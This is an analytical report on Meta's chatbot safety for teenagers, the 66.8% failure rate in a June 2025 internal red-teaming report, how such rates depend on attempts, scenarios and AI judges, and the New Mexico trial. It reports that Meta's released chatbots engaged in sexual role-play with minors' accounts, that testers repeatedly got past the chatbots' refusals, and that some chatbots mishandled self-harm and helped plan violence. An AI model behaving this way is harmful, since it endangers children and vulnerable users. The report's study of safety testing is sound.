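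Mosseri and Wang's updated post says Meta paused teenagers' access because it was building a new version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version. The post does not mention the lawsuit or any test results. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reported that the company still planned a special version for teenagers. The pause was nevertheless the strongest protection Meta had introduced, because a teenager who cannot open a character cannot receive its replies, whether or not the filters work. But it came more than seven months after the June 2025 report, which makes it hard to argue that the results in that report led to quick action on the released chatbots.

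The later changes concern the assistant. In April 2026, Meta began giving parents in five countries who supervise a teenager's account a list of the topics the teenager had raised with Meta AI over the previous week. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) also announced a council of outside experts to advise on the company's AI products for teenagers.

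In July Meta began alerting supervising parents in the US, UK, Australia and Canada when a conversation suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), an AI system flags the conversation and a person reviews it before the alert goes out. More than 75 clinicians had also judged the assistant's replies to hundreds of prompts on these subjects, and Meta used their comments to keep it from ending such conversations too abruptly. Their review directly checked how a released chatbot handled one of the categories in the June 2025 report, but the announcement omits the number of replies they found inappropriate. Parents could also choose a stricter setting in which the assistant refuses more kinds of request.

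On 5 October Meta extended the supervision tools to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see topics there but cannot read the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). In November *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (MobileSyrup, 2026) reported the worldwide expansion of a system that moves users into a teen account if it estimates that they are between 13 and 17, even if they signed up as adults.

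The pause on characters seems to have lasted throughout. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a help page updated in 2026, still tells parents that teenagers "can only chat with Meta AI and not AI characters". As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have announced the new version for teenagers.

Meta's stated safeguards for teenagers using its chatbots are therefore stronger than they were in June 2025. They depend on Meta recognising teenagers who give a false age, and the topic lists and alerts reach only parents who have set up supervision. Meta reported in April that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but did not give the number. For everyone else, safety depends mainly on how the assistant responds.

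## What a 66.8% failure rate measures

The numbers of tests and failures behind the 66.8% figure are not public, and a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone what Meta's testers counted as a test or a failure. Depending on those choices, the same chatbot could have a failure rate anywhere from a few percent to nearly 100%.

### From scenarios to a percentage

Testers first choose scenarios, deciding for each one what the simulated user wants, who the user claims to be and how hard the user pushes. The scenarios can imitate ordinary conversations or concentrate on requests that have already caused trouble, as some of Meta's tests of Llama 2 did. OpenAI takes the harder approach and builds its main safety tests around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card in which it published that model's safety results.

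Test results can depend on the wording of a request as well as its subject. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models with the same harmful requests in five forms, including English, Chinese and a mixture of languages. The safety results changed with the form, so a test set with only one version of each request can give a misleading figure. The public knows the names of three categories of harm from the June 2025 report, but nothing about the scenarios in them.

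The testers then run the scenarios. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same message may get a refusal on one attempt and a violating response on the next. A tester can send each message once, send it many times, or keep the conversation going and adapt to the replies. It is not public which method Meta's testers used.

Next, a trained person or another AI model with written instructions judges each answer against a policy. Nobody outside the case knows which kind of judge Meta's tests used, or whether that judge applied the company's permissive chatbot standards or its stricter stated policies.

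The final step is to divide the failures by the total, and the result depends on whether the tester counts replies or conversations. If a chatbot gives ten replies in a conversation and one breaks the policy, the failure rate is 10% counted by reply and 100% counted by conversation. Developers use both methods. OpenAI reports the share of its chatbot's messages that comply with its policy in simulated conversations about mental health. Anthropic counts a conversation as a success only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, according to the *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model.

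### Who the simulated user was

The category "child sexual exploitation" could include several kinds of policy violation. A chatbot might talk sexually with a user who appears to be a child, write sexual material about children for an adult, or give an adult information that would help him abuse a child. The public account does not specify whether the simulated user was a child in all of Meta's tests, some of them or none.

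Who the testers pretended to be matters because New Mexico's argument is about minors who use chatbots. If the testers posed as 13-year-olds, every violating response was an example of what the state feared. If they posed as adults who wanted abusive material, the failures would still be grave, but the children in danger would not be the ones using the chatbot, so keeping teenagers off the product would not protect them.

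McCoy's remark that he would not want a user under 18 exposed to some of these conversations suggests that at least some of them involved a simulated child. The remark is not conclusive, because he was judging types of conversation and the reported testimony does not include the ages the testers gave.

Anthropic's child-safety tests show how much of such a category can concern adult users. Its consumer service, claude.ai, is open only to people aged 18 or over. In some of the failures Anthropic describes, the model gave too much detail about how abusers operate after the user claimed an academic or protective purpose. Anthropic also tested whether the model would give technical help to people who wanted to produce or distribute abusive images. A high failure rate on tests like these would be alarming, but it would be weak evidence of how a chatbot talks to a child.

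### Three invented examples

The three examples below use invented numbers, and each varies one thing the public does not know about the June 2025 report.

The precision of a 66.8% failure rate depends on the number of tests. If Meta's testers ran 250 tests and the product failed 167 of them, the failure rate would be 167 ÷ 250, or 66.8%. If those tests were a random sample of all the similar tests Meta could have written, the standard error would be √(0.668 × 0.332 ÷ 250), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error would be 1.96 times that, or about 6 points, so the true rate for such tests would probably lie between 61% and 73%. With 2,500 tests, the margin would be less than 2 points.

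This margin assumes the tests are independent. If the testers wrote only 25 scenarios and tried each in ten slightly different wordings, the product might pass or fail all ten versions of a scenario together. The 250 results would then carry little more information than 25, and the margin would be about 18 points.

If Meta simply divided failures by tests, it must have run at least 184 tests in this category, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 66.8%. The product must have failed at least 123 of them. The margin of error would then be at most 7 percentage points if the tests were independent. The rates reported for two other categories could come from far fewer tests. Seven failures in 11 tests would give the 63.6% reported for crimes and hate, and 17 in 31 would give the 54.8% reported for suicide and self-harm. The minimum of 184 doesn't hold if Meta weighted its tests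 or averaged several scores.

Suppose the testers made 20 independent attempts at each scenario and counted the scenario as failed if any attempt produced a violating response. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, the scenario fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰, which equals 66.8% when *p* is about 5.4%. A chatbot that fails about one attempt in 19 would get the same score on this test as a chatbot that fails two attempts in three would get on a test with one attempt per scenario.

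The calculation assumes that every scenario is equally difficult, but real scenarios vary. At the other extreme, if the product failed two-thirds of the scenarios every time and never failed the rest, the number of attempts would make no difference. Under a 20-attempt rule, a reported rate of 66.8% could therefore reflect an average failure rate per attempt anywhere from about 5.4% to 66.8%.

A failure rate based on single attempts is closer to the experience of one person who sends a message once, while a rate based on repeated attempts is closer to what happens with a determined user, or with a large population in which many people send much the same message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company gave adaptive attackers a limited number of attempts and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help on any of them.

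Suppose the public has 10 million conversations with a chatbot and 1 in 10,000 of them resembles the tests. At a failure rate of 66.8%, the chatbot would fail in 668 of those 1,000 conversations. That is fewer than 7 in every 100,000 conversations overall, which makes the product sound very safe, but all 668 are of a kind that the company forbids because they are dangerous.

The number of violating conversations depends almost entirely on the share of conversations that resemble the tests. If that share were 1 in 100, there would be 66,800 violating conversations, and if it were 1 in a million, there would be about 7. The share has to come from records of use rather than red teaming, because testers decide how many hostile messages to send. The calculation also leaves out any violating responses in conversations that don't resemble the tests.

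### When two rates can be compared

Researchers often call the same fraction an attack success rate, because the attacker succeeds when the chatbot fails. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two such rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each test must measure that quantity accurately. To check both conditions, a reader needs to know what counts as a violation, which requests the test set is supposed to represent and what the attacker may do.

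Published research often fails to meet these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for a rival attack. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues collected 392 answers to each request, under 49 settings, and used the most promising one. They collected only one answer per request for the rival attack. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so most of the gap between the two attacks could come from the extra attempts.

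Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repetition themselves. Another research team had written 160 supposedly harmful requests and reported that a Llama 2 model complied with 31% of them on the first attempt, without any trick. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model each request 50 times, at a setting that makes its choice of words more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. That is almost as high as the 88% scored by the most effective of the 17 attacks in the original study, though the two figures are not exactly comparable because the teams used different judges.

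Some of the 160 requests should not have been in the test. Each was supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but the adult content category included harmless questions about adult websites as businesses. In certain categories, models "failed" between 80% and 94% of the time on the first attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activity against OpenAI's policy and found that one was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

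A high failure rate can therefore mean that the tests were badly chosen. This is less likely with child sexual exploitation, where the worst requests have no innocent reading. But survivors, teachers and worried parents also ask questions about the subject that a chatbot ought to answer, and a careless test set could include some of those.

Red teaming is still useful. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comparisons between rates, but they accept that testers can find valuable examples of bad behaviour without measuring anything. One genuine violation proves that a fault exists. A company can also learn a lot by running identical tests on successive versions of its own product, as long as the judge is equally accurate on each version. If Meta repeated the June 2025 tests after making changes, the trend would be more informative than the single figure.

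### How far to trust the judge

Reading thousands of chatbot answers takes people a long time, so developers often use an AI model to judge them. Meta may or may not have done so in June 2025, but the method is common enough that several recent studies have compared AI judges' ratings with people's.

In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, human annotators labelled 500 answers without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 90.8% of them. In 43 of the 46 disagreements, the judge flagged an answer as unsafe that the annotators considered safe. It missed only 3 answers that they considered unsafe. As a result, the judge flagged 45.2% of the answers, while the annotators flagged 37.2%. The judge had reacted to the topic of these conversations even when the answer was harmless.

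If the judge in Meta's tests had made errors at the same rates, the true failure rate would be about 63% rather than the reported 66.8%. That difference would be too small to change how people view the product.

Judging errors do more damage when someone compares two products. The reported failure rate combines the real violations that the judge catches with the acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems, A and B, that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge catches 76% of A's violations and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable answers, A's reported failure rate will be 46%. If the judge catches 90% of B's violations and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable answers, B's reported rate will be 60%, which makes B look much more dangerous even though the two are equally safe.

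Other studies are more reassuring about AI judges. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) had five AI models vote on each answer. Their majority vote on whether an answer was harmful matched the consensus of three human annotators in 89.6% of 500 cases. In the study of differently worded requests, the AI judge and a human annotator both assessed whether the model had provided harmful help in 185 answers. Their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

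A human judge would not have removed all doubt from the June 2025 figures, because people also disagree with one another. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), AI judges and human annotators scored the severity of the same answers, and the AI judges' scores matched the annotators' about as closely as the annotators' scores matched each other's. That result rests on only 80 examples.

Some subjects are also harder to judge than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges are better at recognising explicit harms, such as violence, than bad advice in regulated fields, such as finance. Judges often disagreed about the same material. The child sexual exploitation category probably contains both easy and hard cases. An explicit sexual description is easy to recognise, but a flattering reply to a supposed 13-year-old requires more judgment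 and a clear policy.

### Results from other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish child-safety results as success rates, which the table below converts into failure rates. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user's first message.

| Test | Model and setting | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: child safety, single requests | Claude Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 0.10% |
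| Anthropic: child safety, single requests | Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai | 0.02% |
| Anthropic: child safety, longer conversations | Claude Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 16% |
| Anthropic: child safety, longer conversations | Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai | 0% |
| OpenAI: "sexual/minors", difficult examples | GPT-5.5 Instant | 17.1% |
| OpenAI: "sexual/minors", difficult examples | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
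| OpenAI: sexual content, users under 18 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 11.2% |
| OpenAI: sexual content, users under 18 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% |

Every figure in the table is far below 66.8%, but this does not show that the tested product was several times worse than its competitors. Failure rates also depend on the type of test and the system prompt. When Anthropic tested one model on one subject, the model failed 0.1% of single requests but 16% of longer conversations. Adding the claude.ai system prompt reduced the 16% to zero.

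Anthropic's longer conversations also differ from anything publicly known about Meta's tests. Its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Each conversation is then graded under rules specific to its area of risk, so Anthropic warns readers not to compare scores across categories. The same caution applies to the June 2025 report. The tested product's failure rate was 12 percentage points higher for child sexual exploitation than for suicide and self-harm, but the testers may simply have written harder scenarios for child sexual exploitation.

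OpenAI's figures for the same named model change from one document to the next. The scores OpenAI reported when it introduced GPT-5.5 Instant imply a failure rate of 19% on "sexual/minors", while those in the August 2026 card imply 17.1%. For GPT-5.3 Instant, the rate went from 15.5% to 12.8%. OpenAI says it takes comparison figures from the latest versions of older models, and that its policies, graders and test sets change over time. It advises against comparing scores directly with those in earlier cards. Since OpenAI's own scores are not comparable across a few months, an outsider is unlikely to be able to compare them with the results of a Meta test of unknown design.

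The August card was also OpenAI's first to include tests designed for users under 18. These come closer to New Mexico's concern than most published results, because they check the model against stricter rules for teenagers on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and self-harm. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences on these tests between GPT-5.6 and the older models, even though the failure rate for sexual content fell from 11.2% to 2.9%, so the test set was probably small.

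The same card reports different results for self-harm in testing and in live use. In long simulated conversations on the subject, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke the policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it did not see an increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It promised to investigate the difference. The card gives no figures for the live trial, which may have been too small to detect an increase, so this is weak evidence that the test was wrong. It does show that OpenAI could not predict one result from the other, even with access to both kinds of data.

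Low failure rates have not satisfied outside testers. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's service for teenagers and found that it failed in five key areas. OpenAI and Common Sense Media may have used different scenarios, or one may have applied stricter standards. A developer measures compliance with its own policy, and a parents' group may think the policy allows too much.

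Both companies now have newer models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The figures in the table are therefore more useful as a guide to how developers test than to how their current chatbots behave.

A fair comparison would test each product on the same scenarios, with the same number of attempts, and use a judge whose accuracy the testers had checked separately for each product. Meta's tests of rival chatbots could supply part of that comparison. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* reports that an internal document from Covalen, a contractor on the project, described the results as "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance".

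### Claims the figure can and cannot support

If Meta counted in the ordinary way, its testers recorded at least 123 failures on child sexual exploitation. Some may have been minor and others may have been the judge's mistakes, but it is very unlikely that all were. The figure is good evidence that the tested product could break Meta's policy on this subject, and that Meta knew this by June 2025. That would have been a good reason to fix the product or not release it, even if the tests were extremely hard.

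The 66.8% figure is the share of tests the chatbot failed, so it does not support the phrase "nearly 70% of the time" in the first version of the Axios article, which described a share of use. It also does not show that the tested product was more dangerous than ChatGPT or Claude.

The 66.8% failure rate helps Meta no more than it helps the state, because a hard test and an unsafe product can produce the same rate. Meta could show which explains the rate without publishing any prompts, by releasing the number of tests, the attempts per test, the age of the simulated user, the policy and the method of judging.

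## Whether users ever met the behaviour the tests found

McCoy told the jury that the June 2025 report gave "outcomes of the product when it was deployed". The same day, Stone wrote on X that "after our red teaming efforts revealed concerns, we did not launch this product". Taken at face value, McCoy's statement means that people were using a chatbot that had failed two-thirds of its tests on child sexual exploitation, while Stone's means that it was never released to the public.

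A plain falsehood would have been risky for either man. McCoy was under oath, and Meta's lawyers had the same document and could cross-examine him about it. Stone was making a public claim that the state's lawyers could check against the records Meta had given them. So the two may have been describing the same events in different words.

### "Deployed" and "launched"

Deploying a program means installing it on servers and running it, whether for the company's own staff, a small trial group or everyone. Launching a product normally means offering it to the public, so a chatbot can be deployed without ever being launched. If only Meta's employees used the tested product, no teenager received its violating responses. But some teenagers may have received them if Meta tried the product on a small share of ordinary accounts, and Stone's statement would then be accurate but misleading. Meta's access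 logs would show who could open the product, and when.

McCoy may instead have meant that Meta tested the finished chatbot, with the instructions and filters that users would get. In that case, Meta couldn't argue that a filter would have caught the bad replies, but it's still possible that nobody outside the company had used the product. The report's description of its method should show which meaning is correct.

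A third possibility is that Meta was testing an update to something it had already released, such as a new version of Meta AI Studio, a new feature, or a new language model for its existing chatbots. McCoy could have seen the Studio's name in the document and called the product deployed, while Stone was talking about an update that Meta held back. Users would then have had the older version, which may or may not have had the same faults. Settling this would require comparing the version or model name in the June 2025 report with Meta's release history.

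If the tested product was the Studio as the public knew it, few teenagers should have been able to use it under their real age by then. On 29 April 2025, reporters tried to open the Studio from several Instagram accounts with birth dates under 18 and got an error message, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*. Adult accounts still worked, so teenagers who had given a false age could presumably still get in. The block may also have been incomplete. Common Sense Media wrote in its assessment that August that teenagers could talk to AI characters in Meta's apps, including some made by other users.

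Alternatively, one of the two men may have been wrong. McCoy was summarising one document among many and may have misspoken. Stone replied within a day and may not have had time to trace the product's history. Axios may also have quoted only part of a longer answer that would have made McCoy's meaning clear. If McCoy misspoke, the failure rates describe a chatbot that users never used. If Stone was mistaken, they are the only published failure rates from Meta's own child-safety tests of a chatbot that people were using.

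McCoy probably believed the product was already out. His wider claim, as Hughes reported it, was that Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing. A document showing that Meta tested a chatbot, found it unsafe and held it back would be odd evidence for that claim, while tests run after a release would fit it much better. But McCoy could have misunderstood the document, so his belief doesn't establish that the product had been released.

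The easiest record to check is probably Courtroom View Network's video of his cross-examination. If Meta's lawyers knew that the product had never launched, they had good reason to ask him about it in front of the jury, and his answer might show what he meant by "deployed". The June 2025 report should identify the product, and Meta's file on the launch decision should show what happened to it.

In September 2025 the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg to request similar records. It asked for the dates, scope and results of every safety test Meta had run on its chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, along with the documents, by 17 October. A complete answer would probably have included the June 2025 report, unless Meta read the letter's phrase "your AI chatbot products" as covering only released products. No answer appears to be public.

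### Sexual conversations with released chatbots

The evidence is much better for chatbots that the public could use. Starting in January 2025, reporters for The Wall Street Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI and with user-made AI characters. In some, they used Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and sometimes also gave the chatbot an age and school grade at the start. In others, they posed as adults talking to a character with the persona of a minor.

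Meta AI and the user-made characters both took part in sexual role-play and sometimes steered conversations toward it. When users said they were under age, Meta AI routinely worked their age into the scenario. It often refused or changed the subject first, but the reporters could regularly get past its refusals. They also looked at user-made companions that Meta had approved and recommended as "popular". The vast majority would take part in sexual scenarios with adults, and one presented itself as a 12-year-old.

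Meta called the Journal's testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use its companions, which is a fair objection to any claim about how often the behaviour occurs. The Journal did not publish the share of its conversations that became sexual, so readers can't compare its results with a failure rate.

The objection is less convincing about the effort needed to produce this behaviour. In the Journal's exchanges, the chatbots moved quickly from innocent scenes to romantic and sexual ones, which matches the Meta employee's internal note about earlier red teaming. A Meta spokesman, by contrast, referred to people who "want to spend hours manipulating our products".

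In the days before it published its article on 26 April, the Journal found that Meta AI still often allowed romantic or sexual role-play with a user who claimed to be under age, even after Meta had tightened the limits for teenagers' accounts. The new limits seem to have depended on the age recorded for the account, so they would not have protected a teenager who had signed up as an adult. Meta was also slow to act on particular characters. One sexualised character with a schoolchild persona was still available two months after the Journal sent Meta transcripts of its conversations.

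Common Sense Media found that by August Meta AI was much better at filtering sexual content for teenagers, though it didn't always block explicit role-play. Its testers tried the chatbot and its companion characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the separate Meta AI app, using accounts with teenagers' ages. Some of the characters sent the testers sexualised pictures of themselves.

The filters worked worst when a conversation was dangerous but contained no explicit words. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), submitted to a Senate subcommittee by Common Sense Media's senior director for AI programmes, describes a test in which a user with a 14-year-old's account told Meta AI about sexual misconduct by a teacher. The chatbot kept asking questions and never suggested telling a trusted adult or the authorities. A filter that searches for forbidden words would miss such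 a conversation, and a failure rate could easily leave it out because the chatbot wrote nothing explicit.

### Self-harm, violence and hate

Outside testers have also covered the other two categories in the June 2025 report. Common Sense Media worked with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine on self-harm. Torney told the senators that when the testers' messages clearly contained self-harm or suicidal content, only about one conversation in five led to an appropriate crisis response. In some conversations the chatbot took part in planning the harm. He did not give the total number of conversations, but he said The Washington Post had reviewed the tests and independently corroborated many of the results.

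One success in five implies a failure rate of about 80%, well above the 54.8% in the June 2025 report. This does not show that the released chatbot was worse than the tested product, because the two rates use different standards. Common Sense Media counted a conversation as a failure if the chatbot did not offer suitable help, whereas the June 2025 report counted responses that broke Meta's own policy. A bland reply to a desperate message might fail Common Sense Media's standard without breaking Meta's policy.

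Meta later acknowledged that its policy at the time had allowed its chatbots to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and romance, according to MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training*. The company was not admitting that the chatbots had encouraged harm, but teenagers could evidently have such conversations on its released products within its rules.

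Common Sense Media gave Meta two business days' notice before publishing its findings on 28 August 2025. Torney complained that only Meta's crisis communications staff replied, while other AI companies usually send their safety teams. He also said that Common Sense Media could still obtain harmful replies on 12 September, although Meta had said the problems were fixed. Meta had announced new training for its chatbots only two weeks earlier, so the retest shows that the fix was not immediate. His example concerned an eating disorder, so it is not evidence about sexual conversations.

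After a later round of tests, Common Sense Media (2025) reported in November that four leading chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, had recently improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm. All four still consistently failed to recognise other signs of mental illness.

The August assessment found that Meta AI went along with slurs and extremist material when testers using teenagers' accounts introduced them. Common Sense Media gave examples but no count.

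The most recent published test of Meta AI on younger users' accounts is a March 2026 study by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots, including Meta AI, with 18 scenarios about planning violent attacks. Eight of the chatbots were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The two that mostly refused were Claude and Snapchat's My AI, so Meta AI was among the eight. This result makes it easier to believe the tested product's 63.6% failure rate on crimes and hate, but harder to treat that rate as proof that Meta was unusually careless.

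The researchers ran those tests in November and December 2025, before Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters. No test of sexual conversations with Meta's chatbots since the pause appears to be public.

### What simulated teenagers can show

All these testers were adults pretending to be someone else, and Meta's complaint about the Journal could apply to any of them. Common Sense Media tries to limit the problem by imitating ordinary use. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the prompts follow the topics and questions that young people raise, in both single messages and longer conversations. Its researchers draw on text from teenagers' real use of AI and adopt personas ranging from curious to vulnerable to provocative.

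Testers using a provocative persona will find more failures than testers using a curious one, and Common Sense Media does not publish separate results for each. It also campaigns on the issue. On the day it released the assessment, it announced a petition urging Meta to keep children off its AI companions, so it may describe its worst examples at greater length than its typical ones. The Washington Post's corroboration is useful because it means that somebody outside the campaign obtained similar replies.

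eWeek reported that Meta tested rival chatbots in much the same way, with contractors writing from dummy accounts. The company evidently thinks that tests with simulated teenagers can reveal something about a public chatbot. It can still say, without contradicting itself, that such tests don't show how often real teenagers receive bad replies.

### Real users

The evidence about real users is thin. The most direct evidence comes from people who worked on Meta's AI characters, who told The Wall Street Journal that product staff had tried and failed to steer users toward travel plans, sport and homework. They said the dominant use was "companionship", which often had romantic overtones. If that is right, the Journal's reporters were exaggerating a common use of the characters. However, the description covers users of all ages, and a romantic conversation between an adult and a character with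 an adult persona differs from the failures in the June 2025 report.

A very large number of people could have had such conversations. In a May 2025 letter published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), state attorneys general told Meta that nearly a billion people were using its AI assistant each month. In New Mexico, Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024, according to testimony based on Meta's internal data that Biedscheid cites in his judgment for the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico. By the summer of 2025, Meta AI was available to every teenager on Instagram, and Torney said they couldn't turn it off. The number of teenagers who used it is not public, nor is the number who received a violating response.

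On 7 May 2026, the court heard from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation who directs the Cybersecurity Institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst's Manning College. He explained how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and how dangerous this is for users under 18. This testimony takes up about eight pages of the transcript, and Biedscheid summarises it in one sentence of his judgment for the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico.

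The word "can" describes what the chatbots would do if someone tried. The judge's sentence does not give the source of Levine's opinion, the version of the chatbot or the number of people affected. A press account of the same day, *Meta has ability to verify users' age, reduce CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) (Hughes, 2026), describes Levine's advice on age checks, nude images and a one-strike rule for offenders, but does not mention any testimony about chatbots.

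Biedscheid went a little further than "can". He introduced the testimony by writing that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way". Later in the judgment, he wrote that Meta had been surprised to find adolescents and others "not using the chatbots as instructed and intended". In both passages, he describes the misuse as something that happens. These passages are the closest thing on the public record to a finding that real users had these conversations, although the judge does not say how many users did or how many of them were children.

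Meta's lawyer Daniel Dorris suggested to Levine that, for all Levine knew, Teen Accounts, Instagram's restricted accounts for minors, might have made teenagers dramatically safer. Levine replied that Meta should then find it easy to keep the settings in place, Hughes reported. That is a good argument for a court order, but it doesn't show how well the newer protections were working, and this gap in Levine's evidence may matter here too. Meta had paused teenagers' access to AI characters by the time Levine testified, so some of the misuse by adolescents that he described may no longer have been possible on accounts that Meta recognised as belonging to teenagers.

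### How close these tests come to the June 2025 report

The June 2025 report is dated six weeks after the Journal's article and twelve weeks before Common Sense Media's assessment, the two main outside investigations. Meta was changing its safeguards throughout this period. It had just tightened restrictions on sexual role-play for registered teenagers, but in March its head of generative AI safety, Ella Irwin, had told a conference that some companies were rolling back guardrails that were "a little too much", as 404 Media reported. The chatbot's result on the same scenario could therefore have changed between January and June, from fail to pass or from pass to fail.

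The testers also used different standards. The Journal and Common Sense Media judged replies by what they thought acceptable for a teenager, so they could have failed replies that Meta would have passed under its content standards at the time. Some of Meta's scenarios may also have involved adults seeking abusive material, which the tests from teenagers' accounts did not cover.

For these reasons, the outside tests can't confirm the 66.8% figure or show which product it describes. They do support the more limited conclusion that, both before and after June 2025, chatbots Meta had released to the public engaged in sexual role-play with accounts that belonged to minors or were presented as theirs, and handled self-harm badly. A teenager could have encountered the same kinds of failure on a released chatbot, even if Stone is right that Meta never launched the tested product.

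The dispute over "deployed" still matters for judging Meta's conduct, because leaving a product in use after such results is much worse than holding it back.

In its September 2025 letter, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism also asked Meta for the number of its users under 18 and for every instance in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to block, self-harm content or sexual interactions with a young user. With this information, investigators could begin to estimate how common the failures were outside a test.

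## Whether internal safety tests should be used as evidence

The public knows about the June 2025 report only because Biedscheid made Meta hand over chatbot records that included it, and a witness then discussed it in front of the jury. Meta had tried to prevent both. The dispute matters beyond New Mexico because every large AI developer keeps such records. If a company's safety tests can be used against it in court, the company may test less or write less down.

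### How the report reached the jury

Before the trial, the attorney general's office filed two motions about evidence it could not get, according to Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. One accused Meta of refusing to fully produce its internal chatbot records. The other concerned Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who says the company's lawyers interfered with research on young people's safety. Meta had declined to consent to a subpoena for him. Its lawyers told the state by email that the records and his testimony were irrelevant and went beyond an earlier court order.

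On 10 October 2025, Meta complained that it had too little time to produce the chatbot records. The complaint had some merit, since the trial was four months away and the suit was originally about social media. But Torrez won at the hearing on 7 November. Axios reported that it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce, so the ruling may have covered only part of Meta's red teaming. The June 2025 report was probably among the documents Meta then produced.

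A judge can keep a document from the jury even after one side has obtained it in discovery. Each side can demand material that would be inadmissible at trial if it might lead to admissible evidence, so Meta could try again to keep chatbots out of the trial. In January 2026 it filed a motion in limine, a pretrial request that the judge keep certain evidence or arguments from the jury. Meta asked to exclude any mention of chatbots, self-harm, statewide harms, its wealth, earlier cases against it, or an app for rating people's looks that Zuckerberg had made in college.

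In Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026), Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who had previously defended Meta, described the listed requests about wealth, earlier cases and the college app as fairly standard, but called those about self-harm, statewide harms and chatbots "quite aggressive". He added that an outsider could not easily tell whether Meta had a specific reason for them.

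No ruling on the chatbot request appears to be public, and Biedscheid does not mention it in his August judgment for the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico. He kept most evidence of statewide harm from the jurors, but on 26 February a child psychiatrist, Kimothi Cain, told them that she was increasingly seeing self-harm and suicide attempts. They had already heard McCoy testify about chatbots. Biedscheid must therefore have denied the chatbot request, granted only part of it or allowed an exception during the trial.

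His choice among these would affect how the jurors understood the report. If he admitted the test results but excluded the employees' emails about chatbots, the jurors saw a failure rate without the documents that best explain Meta's decisions.

### Relevance and unfair prejudice

New Mexico's Rules of Evidence are largely modelled on the federal ones. Under Rule 11-401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. That is a low bar, and the June 2025 report shows what Meta knew about the dangers of one chatbot.

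If Meta never launched that chatbot, however, there were no users for the company to mislead about it. The report would then matter only as evidence about Meta's released chatbots or the company's product testing in general. It is probably still relevant, but its connection to the case is weaker than the failure rates suggest.

Rule 11-403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Prejudice is unfair when it pushes jurors toward a verdict for a bad reason, such as disgust. Harm to one side's case is not enough, since most useful evidence does that. A high percentage beside the words "child sexual exploitation" could prejudice jurors unfairly. It could also mislead them, as the first version of the Axios article misled readers.

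The word "substantially" still favours admission, and judges have milder options than excluding evidence. Biedscheid could have told the jurors that the percentages did not measure how often users received such replies, or required both sides to state plainly whether Meta had launched the product. It is not known whether he did either.

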